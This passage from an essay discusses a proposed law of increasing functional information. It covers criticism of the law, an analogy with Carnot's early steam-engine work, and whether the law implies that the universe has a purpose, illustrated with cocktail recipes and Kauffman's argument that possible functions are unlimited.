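Wang also reports that Hector Zenil, who works on the theory of algorithms, considers the law redundant. Short programs produce simple, modular structures more often than long ones produce intricate structures, and Zenil thinks this already explains why functional information rises when selection acts on a random collection. Wang compares the law to early work on steam engines. Sadi Carnot studied their efficiency in 1824, four decades before Rudolf Clausius defined entropy, so a principle can be sound before anyone can calculate with it. But Carnot's contemporaries could measure an engine's efficiency and agree on the result, whereas the value of functional information depends on the function a researcher specifies.

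### Whether the universe has a purpose

Interviewers and reviewers have tended to read the law as bearing on purpose as well as information. Nautilus' *Time Brings Order to the Universe* introduced the book with the chemist Peter Atkins's 1984 claim that the second law of thermodynamics had shown us "the purposelessness of nature." In *Is There a Second Arrow of Time?*, a podcast episode of August 2026, Michael Shermer asked Hazen and Wong whether their theory implies that the universe has a purpose.

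Their published statements are in tension. In the reply to Root-Bernstein, they deny that anything drives nature towards a goal and say they never claimed any "objective moral value" for the presence of more functional information. Yet in a text published by Pioneer Works, a Brooklyn arts centre, they describe the passage from atoms to stars, planets and life as the manifestation of "a universal imperative" and write that nature "embraces some configurations while rejecting others." An imperative is a command, and embracing one thing while rejecting another implies a preference. The law itself contains neither a command nor a preference, only the conditional claim that functional information increases if there is selection for a function.

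Readers can easily mistake the proposed law for a law of progress. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a review of biological theory, restates it as a tendency for life to progress towards greater integration and coordination, with cognition among the results. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* is more careful, adopting the phrase "selection for function" but warning that the word "function" may mislead. For example, a tumour's cells persist, spread and produce new variants, so its survival counts as success by the same standard that applies to a healthy organ.

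In an interview with Carnegie Science, Wong used cocktails as an example. Bartenders have tried a great many mixtures, and the recipes that survive are the ones that taste good, so the functional information of drink recipes has increased. The example works well because everyone knows what the drinks are for. Drinkers supplied the function by wanting drinks that taste good, and their preferences then determined which recipes survived. Without drinkers, some mixtures would still separate more slowly than others, but there would be no reason to call the slower ones better drinks.

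Functional information is always information about some function x, which makes it difficult to turn the law into a purpose for living things. The proposal that organisms exist to increase functional information is incomplete until someone specifies x. If x is survival, the claim becomes that organisms exist to get better at surviving, and the number of bits only measures how rare that ability is. If x is itself the increase of functional information, someone still has to specify which function that information concerns. Stuart Kauffman, a complexity theorist who welcomed the proposed law, argues that an object's possible uses are unlimited and that no one can list them in advance. If he is right, there is no complete list of functions from which to derive a purpose for life.
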